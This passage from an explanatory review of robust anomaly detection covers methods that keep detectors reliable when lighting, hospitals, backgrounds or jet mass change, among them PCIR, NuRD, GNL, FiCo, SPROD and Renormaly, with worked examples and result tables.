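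If the border classifier memorised its training images, it would give every correct label a probability near 1, every weight would be about 0.5, and the reweighting would change nothing. Puli and colleagues avoid this by estimating each image's weight with a model trained on other images.

They also tried the border method on chest X-rays from two collections. In training, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one collection and 90% of the healthy cases from the other, and they reversed these proportions for testing. A model trained the ordinary way was right only 37% of the time, worse than a coin toss. With a four-pixel border as the nuisance, accuracy rose to 61%, a large improvement but still poor for diagnosis. The scanner affects the whole image, and the border may not capture everything that differs between the collections.

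For outlier detection on Waterbirds, Zhang and Ranganath found that using the image border as the nuisance worked about as well as using the true background label. It would work less well if the birds often reached the border, because parts of the bird would then be included in the nuisance.

### When every training example is normal

Reweighting does nothing when a factory trains its detector only on defect-free parts. There is only one class, so p(y) and p(y | z) are both 1, and so is every weight. For this case, Carvalho and colleagues designed a penalty that needs only an environment label for each normal example.

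They start from a causal graph, a diagram of what influences what. For their tissue slides it works as follows:

- W, whether the tissue has a tumour, influences the relevant features Xₐ, such as the shape of the cells. It may also influence the nuisance features Xₑ, such as the colour of the stain.
- E, the hospital, influences only Xₑ.
- The network computes the representation Z from Xₐ and Xₑ together.

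If Z depends only on Xₐ, as it should, then it is independent of the hospital, E, unless a common cause links tumours and hospitals. For instance, if one hospital specialises in cancer, a good representation will differ between hospitals because one has more tumours. Z then has to be independent of E only among slides with the same tumour status.

Carvalho and colleagues turn this condition into a penalty called partial conditional invariant regularisation (PCIR):

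Ω = Σ MMD( p(Z | W = 0, E = e), p(Z | W = 0, E = e′) )

The sum runs over pairs of different environments e and e′, and W = 0 means normal. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, is a distance between two sets of representations, and it is zero when examples from different sets are on average as similar as examples from the same set. Suppose all the normal slides from one hospital have the representation 0 and all those from another have 2. If the similarity of two slides at distance d is exp(−d²/2), it is 1 within each hospital and 0.135 between them, so the squared MMD is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.135 = 1.73. Moving both sets to the same point would make it zero.

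An independence penalty addresses false alarms more directly than reweighting does. If normal slides from every training hospital had the same distribution of representations, one threshold would produce the same false-alarm rate at each hospital.

The penalty is not enough by itself, as a three-coordinate example from Carvalho and colleagues shows. Normal points have x₁ = x₂, with both between 0 and 1, while x₃ marks the environment and is 0 in all the training data. Take a normal point (1, 1, 1) and an anomaly (1, 2, 1), both from a new environment:

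| Coordinates kept | Distance of the normal point from the training data | Distance of the anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| x₁, x₂ and x₃ | 1 | 1.41 |

With x₁ alone, the representation is invariant, but the detector misses the anomaly. With all three coordinates, a threshold of 0.5 flags both points. Only the middle choice separates them at that threshold. *Constrained latent state modeling* (2026) likewise argues that testing for invariance is not enough, since a representation that has collapsed to a single value also contains no information about the nuisance.

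Carvalho and colleagues add the penalty to the detector's original training loss with an adjustable weight, and rely on the original loss to preserve information. As they increased the weight, detection first improved and then got worse. Finding the best weight this way requires examples of anomalies, which many operators don't have.

They added the penalty to six detectors. The next table gives average AUROCs without and with it, for tumours at hospitals absent from training and for birds on the background that was rare in training:

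| Detector | New hospitals, two in training | New hospitals, three in training | Birds on the rare background |
|---|---|---|---|
| STFPM | 0.771 → 0.795 | 0.753 → 0.771 | 0.630 → 0.698 |
| Reverse Distillation | 0.745 → 0.773 | 0.709 → 0.715 | 0.617 → 0.723 |
| CFA | 0.537 → 0.555 | 0.601 → 0.603 | 0.705 → 0.759 |
| MeanShifted | 0.712 → 0.773 | 0.715 → 0.739 | 0.629 → 0.726 |
| CSI | 0.535 → 0.601 | 0.556 → 0.618 | 0.626 → 0.674 |
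| Red PANDA | 0.654 → 0.738 | 0.696 → 0.761 | 0.691 → 0.721 |

The penalty improved every average. Carvalho and colleagues report gains of 2 to 8 points for tumours and 5 to 15 for birds. The tumour range fits the results with two training hospitals, but with three the gains were 0.2 to 6.5 points. For birds, their detailed results show gains of only 3 to 10.6 points. The choice of detector mattered as much as the penalty. With three training hospitals, STFPM without the penalty beat four of the other five detectors with it.

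On pictures of clothing, the penalty raised the AUROC of the five detectors tested by 2 to 6 points after changes to hue, texture, lightness and position. Without these changes, three of the five lost between 1 and 2 points.

None of these results is a false-alarm rate. Carvalho and colleagues compute each AUROC within a single environment, so a new stain could still cause many false alarms at a fixed threshold.

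PCIR's main limit is that it can align only normal data. Suppose tumours absorb more stain than healthy tissue, and hospitals differ in how much stain they use. Aligning the healthy slides would push the network to ignore stain strength, and it might then miss tumours that differ mainly in colour. Carvalho and colleagues conjecture that aligning normal data is enough when being anomalous does not affect the nuisance features. That is plausible for a digit on a coloured background, but they have not proved it.

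Like Red PANDA, the penalty tends to erase any relevant difference between the normal examples of different environments. Several nuisances make the task even harder, since 12 combinations of camera and lamp, for example, give 66 pairs to align.

### Jet mass and false discoveries in physics

In particle physics, a nuisance can make a detector's false alarms look like a discovery. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider flag unusual jets and plot their masses, and a new particle would show up as a bump in the plot. Suppose there are 1,000 ordinary jets in each of ten mass ranges. A detector that flags 8% of them in nine ranges and 30% in the tenth produces 80 false alarms in each of the nine and 300 in the tenth, so the plot has a bump even though there is no new particle. Gandrakota (2023) notes in *Robust anomaly detection using NuRD* that the same dependence on mass can also hide the bump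 from a real particle.

In *Robust Anomaly Detection for Particle Physics Using Multi-Background Representation Learning*, Gandrakota, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore treat mass as the nuisance. They trained a classifier on two known kinds of simulated jets, QCD jets (from quarks and gluons) and jets from W and Z bosons. They sorted the jets into narrow mass ranges and weighted each jet by N/nᵢ, where N is the number of jets of its kind and nᵢ is the number of those in its mass range. A jet gets a weight of 100 if its range contains 1% of its kind, and 10 if its range contains 10%. This flattens the mass distribution of both kinds, so mass no longer helps to tell them apart.

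Mass takes many values, so instead of predicting it, the critic learns to distinguish true combinations of representation, class and mass from combinations with shuffled masses. If it can't tell them apart, the representation and class give no information about mass.

They tested the detector on jets from top quarks, which played the part of the unknown particle. The second column of results measures how much the mass distribution of QCD jets changes when only the most anomalous half remain, with 0 meaning no change:

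| Detector | AUROC | Distortion of the mass distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder trained on QCD jets | 0.881 | 0.255 |
| NuRD with the largest class output | 0.914 | 0.168 |
| NuRD with the Mahalanobis distance | 0.884 | 0.118 |

Both versions of NuRD detected top quarks at least as well as the autoencoder and distorted the masses less. Of the two, the version that detected more top quarks also distorted the masses more. Gandrakota and colleagues attribute the remaining distortion to using a penalty instead of a strict constraint. The comparison can't show how much the mass correction contributed, because the autoencoder learned from only one kind of jet and the classifier from two.

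Physicists already have a simpler remedy: setting a separate threshold for each mass range so that every range has the same false-alarm rate. A factory could do the same for each camera. Separate thresholds require knowing the nuisance value of every new input, whereas NuRD needs it only during training. They also leave the ranking within each mass range or camera unchanged, so a cracked part that scores lower than most sound parts from the same camera will still go unnoticed.

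## What can be done when nobody has labelled the nuisance?

Reweighting, independence penalties and Red PANDA all use a label for the nuisance or environment of each training image. Sometimes another feature can replace the label, as the border of a bird picture did for the background. But a lamp affects the whole image, and a factory that has only ever used one lamp has no images taken under another to compare. The usual answer is augmentation, which trains the network to give an image and its altered copies, such as darker ones, similar representations.

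Altered copies of the images supply the extra information that Locatello and colleagues' theorem shows is needed. In the earlier example, an algorithm with only the images couldn't distinguish a part's shape s and brightness b from the mixtures u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2. Suppose each image comes with a copy in which b is higher by 2. Then u rises by 1.41, v falls by 1.41, and s stays the same. A network that must give both images the same representation can keep s, but not u or v.

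A general version of this argument comes from von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They call the features that the alterations leave unchanged "content" and the features that may change "style". Under certain conditions, they prove, contrastive training recovers the content up to a reversible re-expression, even if content and style are correlated. (Le Lan and Dinh's misleading re-expressions are reversible too, so the theorem doesn't guarantee useful anomaly scores.)

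The alterations alone determine what counts as content, so a network that has fully learned to ignore rotation cannot flag a part mounted at the wrong angle. Whoever chooses the alterations is therefore also choosing the nuisance, even without labelling it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues write that designing the alterations with human knowledge "arguably constitutes a form of weak supervision".

### When an altered copy counts as different

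*CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) makes the opposite choice. It rotates copies of each image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and trains the network to push them away from the original, as if they showed something else. The network still learns to pull together copies that differ only by milder edits, such as crops, flips and changes of colour. An extra classifier learns to identify the rotation. The basic score multiplies an image's similarity to its nearest training image by the length of the first image's representation, because training tends to lengthen the representations of normal images.

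They tested both choices on CIFAR-10, with one class as normal and the other nine as anomalies. Without any of the alterations below, the AUROC was 0.879.

| Alteration | Copies pulled together | Copies pushed apart |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.765 | 0.943 |
| Shuffled pieces | 0.731 | 0.907 |
| Noise | 0.855 | 0.893 |
| Blur | 0.880 | 0.892 |

Training the network to ignore rotation lowered the AUROC by 11 points, while training it to recognise rotation raised it by 6. The anomalies weren't rotated images, so these results don't show how well the detector would find parts mounted askew. Presumably a network has to learn a lot about a horse's shape to tell which way up it is, and that also helps it tell a horse from a dog. Invariance to cropping and colour changes helped. When Tack and colleagues stopped training the network to represent cropped copies similarly, the AUROC fell to 0.557,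 and without the colour changes it fell to 0.788.

To choose which copies to push apart, they check how easily an ordinary contrastive detector tells each kind of copy from the originals. On CIFAR-10, rotated copies were the easiest to tell apart, with an AUROC of 0.852. On photographs of textures, which look much the same from every angle, pushing rotated copies apart made detection worse, and using noisy copies worked better. The check finds alterations that look unusual, but these may not matter to an operator. For example, a dim copy of an undamaged part may look very unusual. A detector trained to notice rotation is also likely to raise false alarms if someone remounts the camera sideways, though the experiments didn't test this.

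Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2023) automate the choice of alterations in *End-to-End Augmentation Hyperparameter Tuning for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection*. Their method adjusts the alterations until the altered training images match a batch of unlabelled data, and they report significant gains on subtle industrial defects. If the batch contains defects, the altered images can come to resemble them. But if the batch was also photographed under a new lamp, the method might match the new lighting instead.

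### Aligning originals with altered copies

Cao, Zhu and Pang (2023), in *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift*, use augmentation to prevent false alarms when conditions change. They build on Reverse Distillation, a teacher–student detector from the engine-blade tests. A bottleneck compresses the teacher's features, and the student has to rebuild them from the compressed version.

Their method, generalised normality learning (GNL), makes two altered copies of each normal image and trains with the loss

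L = 0.9 L_ori + 0.05 L_abs + 0.05 L_lowf

L_ori is the original loss. L_abs measures how much the representations of an image and its edited copies differ at the bottleneck, and L_lowf measures the same difference at the student's last block, which rebuilds simple features such as edges. The edits come from AugMix, a standard collection, without shearing and shifting, which could turn a normal image into an anomaly. Leaving those two out keeps the detector sensitive to slanted or misplaced parts, but does not prepare it for a camera that has moved.

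GNL makes another correction at test time. It sorts the values in the early feature maps of the test image and of a randomly chosen normal training image. Each test value then moves part of the way, usually half, towards the training value of the same rank. Suppose the training values are 4, 5, 6 and 7, and a dim image with a scratch has 1, 2, 3 and 12. Moving halfway gives 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 9.5. This halves the effect of the dim light, from 3 to 1.5, but also halves the scratch's distance above the highest training value, from 5 to 2.5. The correction can therefore weaken the evidence of a defect along with the nuisance.

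Chen, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Filter or Compensate*, argue that GNL creates a mismatch between the student's output and the teacher's. Suppose the teacher gives a patch the value 5 in normal light and 3 in dim light. A student that has learned to ignore light gives 5 both times, so the dim patch shows a gap of 2 and looks like a defect. Their method, FiCo, adds a small compensation network after each block of the student. Each network learns from the altered copies to reproduce the effect of the light change on the teacher's output, here −2. During training, a filter also makes the earlier compensation networks imitate the last one, which encourages the student's own blocks to keep only normal features.

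The table gives AUROCs for both methods. The upper rows use factory images from MVTec AD with artificial changes. In the lower rows, the detectors learned from photographs of one class, such as elephants, and had to distinguish it from six other classes in images of several styles.

| Test images | Reverse Distillation | GNL | GNL, as rerun by Chen and colleagues | FiCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory, unaltered | 0.986 | 0.980 | 0.977 | 0.988 |
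| Factory, brightness | 0.965 | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.979 |
| Factory, contrast | 0.941 | 0.975 | 0.965 | 0.979 |
| Factory, blur | 0.989 | 0.978 | 0.970 | 0.985 |
| Factory, noise | 0.901 | 0.941 | 0.937 | 0.950 |
| Photographs | 0.815 | 0.877 | 0.875 | 0.897 |
| Paintings | 0.611 | 0.656 | 0.648 | 0.676 |
| Cartoons | 0.603 | 0.680 | 0.683 | 0.709 |
| Sketches | 0.551 | 0.624 | 0.581 | 0.623 |

GNL clearly improves detection under contrast changes and noise, but does slightly worse on unaltered and blurred images. The alignment seems to matter more than the extra images. When Cao, Zhu and Pang combined AugMix with Reverse Distillation without the two new penalties, the AUROC under noise rose only from 0.901 to 0.910. The training and test-time corrections also complement each other. Averaged over paintings, cartoons and sketches, the AUROC was 0.588 with neither, 0.617 with the training penalties,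 0.611 with the test-time correction and 0.653 with both.

The case for FiCo over GNL is weaker. On sketches, FiCo beats the rerun of GNL by 4 points but only matches GNL's original result. That 4-point difference between two runs of GNL is larger than most of FiCo's gains. Neither method handles a real change of style well, since both score at most 0.71 outside photographs.

None of these figures is a false-alarm rate. The factory changes are also artificial, and real ones did much more harm in Pemula and colleagues' tests. In the Renormaly paper, Cao and colleagues, a different group, estimate nuisance directions from altered images. They argue that GNL and FiCo only partly address the problem because neither corrects the mismatch between test images and the normal reference.

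### Dropping features that vary between groups

Operators often have images in natural groups, such as one folder per site or per month, without knowing what differs between them. Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues (2023) use such groups as environments in *Environment-biased Feature Ranking for Novelty Detection Robustness*. They rank the features of a pretrained network by how much each one varies between environments, then drop those that vary most, without naming a nuisance or retraining the network.

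The ranking uses the Wasserstein distance. For two groups of equal size and a single feature, this is the average gap between values of the same rank. If a feature has the values 1, 2 and 3 at one site and 4, 5 and 6 at another, the distance is 3. If the second site instead has 1, 2 and 4, the distance is 0.33. A feature's score is its average distance over all pairs of environments.

The top-ranked features describe the environment. In a test with nine kinds of landscape, the top 15% of features identified the landscape almost as well as the full set did, whereas a random selection needed 50%. The method assumes that appearance changes more between environments than content does. Where that assumption fails, the method can remove a relevant difference between groups, as Red PANDA can. A single feature can also mix shape and brightness, as u and v do, so dropping it removes information about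 both.

Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Novelty Detection through Style-Conscious Feature Ranking*, tested the method, now called Stylist, on new classes in new environments. The satellite images come from Australia after training on other continents. The drawings come in styles absent from training. The third test pastes objects onto new landscapes, after training data in which 95% of the normal objects appeared in certain landscapes. The table gives AUROCs for a nearest-neighbour detector with all features and with the best selection:

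| Pretrained network | Satellite images | Drawings | Pasted objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.590 → 0.603 | 0.506 → 0.508 | 0.798 → 0.851 |
| CLIP | 0.543 → 0.555 | 0.608 → 0.615 | 0.945 → 0.949 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.586 → 0.591 | 0.651 → 0.658 | 0.967 → 0.968 |

The method helps an older network on artificial data, but adds little to newer ones. The largest gain in the paper was 8 points on satellite images, where another version of the nearest-neighbour detector rose from 0.419 to 0.499, but random guessing would score 0.5.

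Even these gains are optimistic, because Smeu and colleagues report the best result across different numbers of dropped features, including zero, so the reported change can't be negative. The best share of features to keep ranged from 5% to 100%. An operator without examples of anomalies would have no obvious way to choose this share, and performance falls when too few features remain.

### Finding hidden groups from mistakes

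When a detector starts from known classes, the classifier's mistakes can suggest which examples belong to which group. Zohrabi and colleagues use this idea in SPROD, whose miss rates appeared earlier. SPROD assumes that when a simple classifier mistakes a waterbird on land for a landbird, it does so because of the background. The method needs no background labels and doesn't retrain the network.

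SPROD first averages the representations of each class into a prototype and assigns every training image to the nearest one. It then splits each class into the images it assigned correctly and those it assigned to each wrong class, and gives every group its own prototype. Finally, it moves each image to the nearest prototype of its own class and recalculates the averages. The anomaly score is the distance to the nearest prototype of any class.

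Suppose a representation has one number for the bird and one for the background. There are 90 waterbirds on water at (1, 2) and 10 on land at (1, −2), so their prototype is (1, 1.6). Landbirds mirror this, with a prototype at (−1, −1.6). The anomaly scores change as follows:

| Test image | Position | One prototype per class | After the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | (1, −2) | 2.04 | 0 |
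| Empty water scene | (0, 2) | 1.08 | 1 |

Before the split, the normal bird gets a higher anomaly score than the empty scene. After the split, a threshold of 0.5 separates the two. The outlier's score hardly changes, and nearly all of the improvement comes from the rare normal group. The method therefore addresses the cause of false alarms on such groups, although the tests measure missed anomalies.

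SPROD had an average AUROC of 0.850 and an average miss rate of 49.1% over five sets of shared-nuisance outliers, compared with 0.803 and 58.4% for nearest neighbours, the next best method. It can't find a rare group that the simple classifier already gets right. It could also treat a cluster of wrongly labelled images as a rare group and give it a prototype, which would make the detector too likely to accept outliers there. Because SPROD needs at least two classes, it can't be used in a factory whose images are all labelled "normal".

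### Learning from edited rule violations

A factory can make its own anomalies and use them as a second class. In *A Contrastive Teacher-Student Framework for Novelty Detection under Style Shifts*, Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025) create outliers that keep the style of the normal images but change their core features, then train the detector to tell the outliers from the normal images. Efe and Temizel do this for logical anomalies, which are missing, extra or wrongly combined parts.

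Their normal images show five products: breakfast boxes, juice bottles, boxes of pushpins, bags of screws and cable connectors. To simulate a change of conditions, they randomly assign each test image one of seven conditions: unchanged, darkened by 20%, 40% or 60%, or shrunk by 5%, 10% or 15% with the margin filled by repeating the edge pixels. They compute a single AUROC over the mixture and average it over 100 random draws. As in the dim-lamp example, mixing the conditions reveals some of the false alarms that a separate AUROC for each condition would hide.

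| Detector | Unaltered images | Each altered condition separately, on average | Conditions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 0.977 | 0.750 | 0.681 |
| SALAD | 0.964 | 0.856 | 0.623 |
| LogSAD | 0.892 | 0.775 | 0.739 |
| PatchCore | 0.754 | 0.683 | 0.657 |
| Efe and Temizel's classifier | 0.932 | 0.928 | 0.925 |

The first four detectors all score an image at least partly by its distance from normal data. CSAD and SALAD, the best on unaltered images, lose the most points. SALAD loses 34, but 23 of those are lost only when the test images mix conditions, because its scores change with the lighting and zoom. A separate threshold for each condition could recover much of that. CSAD loses 30, and 23 of those are lost even when all the test images share a condition, so changing the threshold would not recover them. At the strongest settings, both detectors rate most normal images as more anomalous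 than the median anomaly in an unaltered image. SALAD also had an advantage in this comparison, because it used maps of the parts made from the unaltered images.

To create the classifier's training data, a person first describes each product. For pushpins, the description is that each of the 15 compartments holds exactly one yellow pin. The language model GPT-5 uses the description to list 20 possible rule violations, such as two pins in one compartment, and writes an editing instruction for each. An image editor then applies one instruction to each normal image. People check the results with the help of another model and discard failed edits. They kept 1,463 of the 1,778 edited training images, or about 82%.

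The classifier learns to separate normal images from each type of violation. Some products need several normal classes. Otherwise, a classifier might learn that cherry juice and orange labels are both normal and then accept cherry juice with an orange label. A clustering step finds such groups automatically. The anomaly score is

S(x) = 1 − Σₖ pₖ(x)

where pₖ(x) is the softmax probability of normal class k.

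The edited image and its original show the same scene in the same light, so the light carries almost no information about the label. Editing directly creates the kind of balance that reweighting is meant to produce. The anomaly score also depends only on the difference between the classifier's two outputs. If the raw outputs are 4 for "normal" and 1 for "two pins", the score is 1/(1 + e³) ≈ 0.05, and it stays the same if dim light lowers both outputs by 2. A score based on distance from normal data has no second term to cancel the effect of the light.

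However, nothing in the training forces dim light to lower both outputs equally. The version of the classifier in the table never trained on darker or zoomed-out images, and Efe and Temizel offer the relative score only as a possible explanation. They say training with blur and noise may have helped. The classifier also starts from DINOv3, which lost much less performance than older networks in the tests on RobustAD, so some of the robustness may come from pretraining. A fair test would compare the classifier with a distance detector that uses the same network and augmentations.

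The classifier also performs worse when conditions don't change. With the bell-curve assumption used earlier for PatchCore, and a threshold that catches 90% of anomalies, the AUROCs imply these rough numbers of false alarms per 1,000 good products:

| Detector | Unaltered images | Conditions mixed |
|---|---|---|
| CSAD | about 60 | about 730 |
| Efe and Temizel's classifier | about 200 | about 230 |

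A factory that keeps its lamps and cameras steady would do better with CSAD. Also training the classifier on dimmed and zoomed-out images raised its AUROC to 0.949 on unaltered images and 0.941 on the mixture, but the test used those same kinds of change.

The method also depends on someone foreseeing what can go wrong. The planned violations for pushpins included a pin outside the compartments and a pin on top of a divider, but the editor produced too few usable images of either, so the classifier trained without them. It might still flag a pin on a divider because that resembles an empty compartment, but Efe and Temizel didn't measure how well it detects kinds of real anomaly that were left out of its training.

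## Is the fault in the features or in the normal reference?

GNL and FiCo, two methods from the previous section, retrain a network on altered images so that a change of light affects its features less. Red PANDA and the independence penalties also change the features. All of these methods assume that the features cause the false alarms. Several papers from 2026 instead attribute false alarms to the normal reference that a detector compares each input with. After a factory replaces its lamps, for example, the features may separate scratched parts from sound ones as well as before, but the reference still describes parts as they looked under the old lamps.

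The earlier detector with one number for shape and one for brightness shows the difference. Its nearest normal image lies at (0, 0), and its threshold is 2. In dim light, a sound part lies at (0.5, 4) and a scratched one at (2.5, 4.5). Their scores are 4.03 and 5.15, so the detector flags both. If the operator keeps the same features but adds one normal image taken in dim light, at (0, 4), the scores fall to 0.5 and 2.55, and the detector flags only the scratched part.

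A fall in accuracy doesn't show whether the features or the normal reference is at fault. Pemula and colleagues summarise a detector's robustness on RobustAD as its average relative drop in performance from the original to the changed conditions, but poor features and an outdated reference could produce the same drop. In their August 2026 work on Renormaly, Cao and colleagues proposed a way to separate the two causes.

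### Splitting the loss into three parts

Let Aₛ be a detector's AUROC in the old conditions and Aₜ its AUROC in the new ones, both with the old reference. Let A_ref be its AUROC in the new conditions after someone updates only the reference. Finally, let Aₛ* and Aₜ* be the best AUROCs that any score could achieve with the same features in the old and new conditions. The loss then splits exactly:

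Aₛ − Aₜ = (Aₛ* − Aₜ*) + (A_ref − Aₜ) + [(Aₜ* − A_ref) − (Aₛ* − Aₛ)]

The first part is information the features have lost, which no detector using them can recover. The second is what a new normal reference recovers. The third is the change in how much of the available information the detector fails to use.

Suppose a detector's AUROC drops from 0.95 to 0.65 under new lamps and rises to 0.93 with an updated reference. If the best possible AUROC is 0.97 under the old lamps and 0.96 under the new ones, the loss of 0.30 consists of 0.01 from lost information, 0.28 that the new reference recovers, and 0.01 from reduced efficiency, because the updated detector is 0.03 below the best possible AUROC and the original was 0.02 below.

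Nobody can measure the best possible AUROCs directly, but the updated detector's score puts an upper limit on the information loss. The detector reached 0.93 with the new features, so the best possible AUROC for those features is at least 0.93. The loss is therefore at most Aₛ* − 0.93, which can't exceed 0.07 because no AUROC exceeds 1. For a detector that reaches only 0.75 after the update, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.25, which is too loose to rule out a large loss.

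Cao and colleagues applied this test to nearest-neighbour detectors on RobustAD, using every changed condition in which a detector had lost at least 5 points. They rebuilt the reference from 16 normal images taken in the new conditions. They also added 16 images to the old reference to control for the amount of data.

| Pretrained network | Median share of the loss recovered | Conditions with at least half recovered |
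|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 95% | 9 of 9 |
| DINOv2 | 93% | 9 of 9 |
| CLIP | 99% | 11 of 11 |
| WRN-50 | 93% | 10 of 11 |

This is strong evidence that an outdated reference caused most of these losses. However, it covers one kind of detector on one collection, and the 16 images came from the same pool as the images used for scoring. If the same part appeared in both sets, the measured recovery would be larger than on a production line. This problem matters a great deal for another method below.

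A new reference also helps much less when the change of conditions wasn't the main problem. Adding four new normal images raised PatchCore's AUROC from 0.708 to 0.848 on RobustAD, but only from 0.711 to 0.731 on the engine blades of AeBAD-S. PatchCore already did badly on those blades in the training conditions.

### Which shifts destroy information?

If a new lamp changes the features of every image in the same reversible way, the features keep all their information, because a detector could undo the change. Cao and colleagues prove that a change does harm when it varies from image to image in a way that hides the defect.

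Their formal version assumes that normal features follow a bell curve with covariance Σ, that a defect adds a fixed vector a, and that the nuisance adds a random vector with mean m and covariance Σₙ. The best possible detector does as well after the shift as before it exactly when

Σₙ Σ⁻¹ a = 0

The mean m doesn't appear, so a constant shift costs nothing, however large it is.

Suppose shape and brightness vary independently among sound parts, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a defect adds 3 to the shape. The best possible AUROC is 0.983. It then depends on the change as follows:

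- A new lamp that lowers every brightness by 4 leaves it at 0.983.
- A flickering lamp, which changes brightness at random, also leaves it at 0.983, because the best detector ignores brightness here.
- A vibrating camera that adds random variation with a variance of 8 to the shape lowers it to 0.760.

The flickering lamp is harmless only because shape and brightness are unrelated. If they have a correlation of 0.8 among sound parts, the best detector uses brightness to predict shape, which puts the defect 5 standard deviations from normal instead of 3. A flicker with a variance of 3 makes that prediction less accurate and reduces the distance to about 3.3.

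The theorem assumes that the new features are the old ones plus an unrelated disturbance. This assumption can fail if light from another angle reveals a dent that didn't show under the old lamp, as may have happened with RobustAD's metal parts.

### Capping a nuisance instead of deleting it

An operator who has just changed the lamps may not yet have verified normal images under the new lighting. For this case, Renormaly uses the old images to estimate the likely effects of a shift. It works on the residuals of a teacher–student detector, and its reference is the average residual at each position across the training images.

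Cao and colleagues edit each training image in 12 ways, seven that change the lighting or colour and five that replace the background. They then subtract the original image's features from those of the edited copy, which largely cancels the content and leaves the effect of the edit. For each kind of edit, they keep the 16 directions in which the features change most.

The simplest correction would be projection, which removes everything along these directions, including any part of a defect that lies there. Renormaly uses a cap instead. Let c be the distance of a patch's residual from the reference along one direction. The energy of the whole image in that direction is

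e = (median of |c| over all patches)²

The source level λ is the median energy of the training images. If e is greater than λ, Renormaly multiplies c at every patch by √(λ/e). Otherwise it changes nothing.

An image with four times the source energy therefore has its coordinates halved. Suppose c is about 1 in ordinary light, so λ = 1. A dim lamp raises c to 2 on most patches, and c is 6 on a scratch. The energy is 4, so the cap reduces c to 1 on the ordinary patches and 3 on the scratch. Projection would reduce both to 0.

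The scratch still has three times the value of its surroundings, but the difference has shrunk from 4 to 2. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the correction can weaken the response to a defect. Using the median protects small defects, because a scratch on a few patches hardly changes it. A stain that covers most of the part would raise the median, and the cap would treat it like a change of lamp.

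They compared the cap with several alternatives, without using any images from the new conditions:

| Correction | AUROC on AeBAD-S | AUROC on RobustAD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Random directions | 0.853 | 0.839 |
| Main directions of variation | 0.861 | 0.850 |
| Nuisance directions, projected out | 0.865 | 0.836 |
| Nuisance directions, capped | 0.876 | 0.854 |

Capping beats projection by 1.1 points on AeBAD-S and 1.8 on RobustAD. But using random directions gives just over a third of the gain, and on RobustAD, using the main directions of variation comes within half a point of the full method. The edited images therefore seem to contribute less than the design of the correction suggests.

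### How far to trust a few new images

Once the operator has some verified normal images, Renormaly can measure the shift directly by averaging their residuals and comparing the average with the old reference. The difference includes both the real shift and chance variation between parts. Applying all of it would fit the reference to the few parts that happened to come first, and other sound parts might then look unusual.

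Renormaly therefore multiplies the correction by a James–Stein weight, named after two statisticians who showed that shrinking an average can make it a better estimate. With k images it is

w = 1 − (total variance / k) / (offset energy)

or zero if this is negative. The offset energy is the squared length of the offset, and the total variance measures how much normal images differ from one another. With an offset energy of 10 and a total variance of 8, one image gives a weight of 1 − 8/10 = 0.2. If the offset stays the same with four images, the weight is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

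In practice the offset would probably shrink as chance differences average out. If the real shift had an energy of only 2, four images would give an offset energy of about 4 on average, and the weight would be about 0.5.

The weight matters most when images are scarce. With one image, it improved AUROC by 1.7 points on both collections compared with applying the full correction. With four, it improved AUROC by 0.2 points on AeBAD-S and 0.5 on RobustAD.

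### How much does the correction add?

Cao and colleagues compared Renormaly with six other detectors, including GNL (which they call ADShift) and FiCo. These are AUROCs with different numbers of normal images from each new condition:

| Detector | AeBAD-S: none | One | Four | RobustAD: none | One | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 0.711 | 0.719 | 0.731 | 0.708 | 0.786 | 0.848 |
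| GNL (ADShift) | 0.747 | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.713 | 0.819 | 0.858 |
| FiCo | 0.601 | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.689 | 0.830 | 0.866 |
| Dinomaly | 0.795 | 0.830 | 0.873 | 0.734 | 0.809 | 0.885 |
| Renormaly | 0.876 | 0.902 | 0.917 | 0.854 | 0.882 | 0.913 |

Without new images, GNL does only slightly better than PatchCore on RobustAD, and FiCo does worse than PatchCore on both collections. Training on altered images evidently prepared GNL and FiCo poorly for these real changes. One normal image raises FiCo's AUROC by 16 points on AeBAD-S. This gain is consistent with an outdated reference but doesn't prove that the reference was at fault, because Cao and colleagues used the new images to fine-tune FiCo's network.

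Much of Renormaly's lead comes from the detector underneath. With DINOv3, the uncorrected detector already scores 0.841 on AeBAD-S, higher than every competitor without new images, and the cap adds only 3.5 points. Older networks gain far more:

| Network | AeBAD-S, before and after the cap | RobustAD, before and after the cap |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-50 | 0.722 → 0.861 | 0.704 → 0.780 |
| CLIP | 0.755 → 0.822 | 0.549 → 0.571 |
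| DINOv2 | 0.783 → 0.906 | 0.758 → 0.854 |
| DINOv3 | 0.841 → 0.876 | 0.830 → 0.854 |

The first row gives the fairest comparison with GNL and FiCo, since all three methods use WRN-50 there. Renormaly is 11 points ahead of GNL on AeBAD-S and 7 points ahead on RobustAD. With one new image on RobustAD, however, FiCo scores 0.830 and Renormaly 0.827, so retraining the features works about as well as correcting the reference in that case. CLIP's result on RobustAD also shows that a correction can't fix a detector that performs badly for other reasons.

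The AeBAD-S averages are a poor measure of robustness. With DINOv3 and no new images, Renormaly scores 0.852 in the training conditions and 0.923 on new backgrounds. The changed conditions are no harder than the original ones, so a high average doesn't mean the method has overcome a large shift.

The cap does little harm when conditions stay the same. On MVTec AD, Renormaly scores 0.992, half a point below the best detector. It adds at most 2.2% to the running time without new images and 4.8% with four.

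The 12 edits don't cover a change of viewpoint, so the cap leaves it in place. The operator then needs images from the new angle that someone has verified are normal. Defects smaller than one patch also remain hard to outline. Cao and colleagues report no false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold, so an operator can't tell from their results whether the old threshold would still work after the correction.

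### Removing whatever differs between new images

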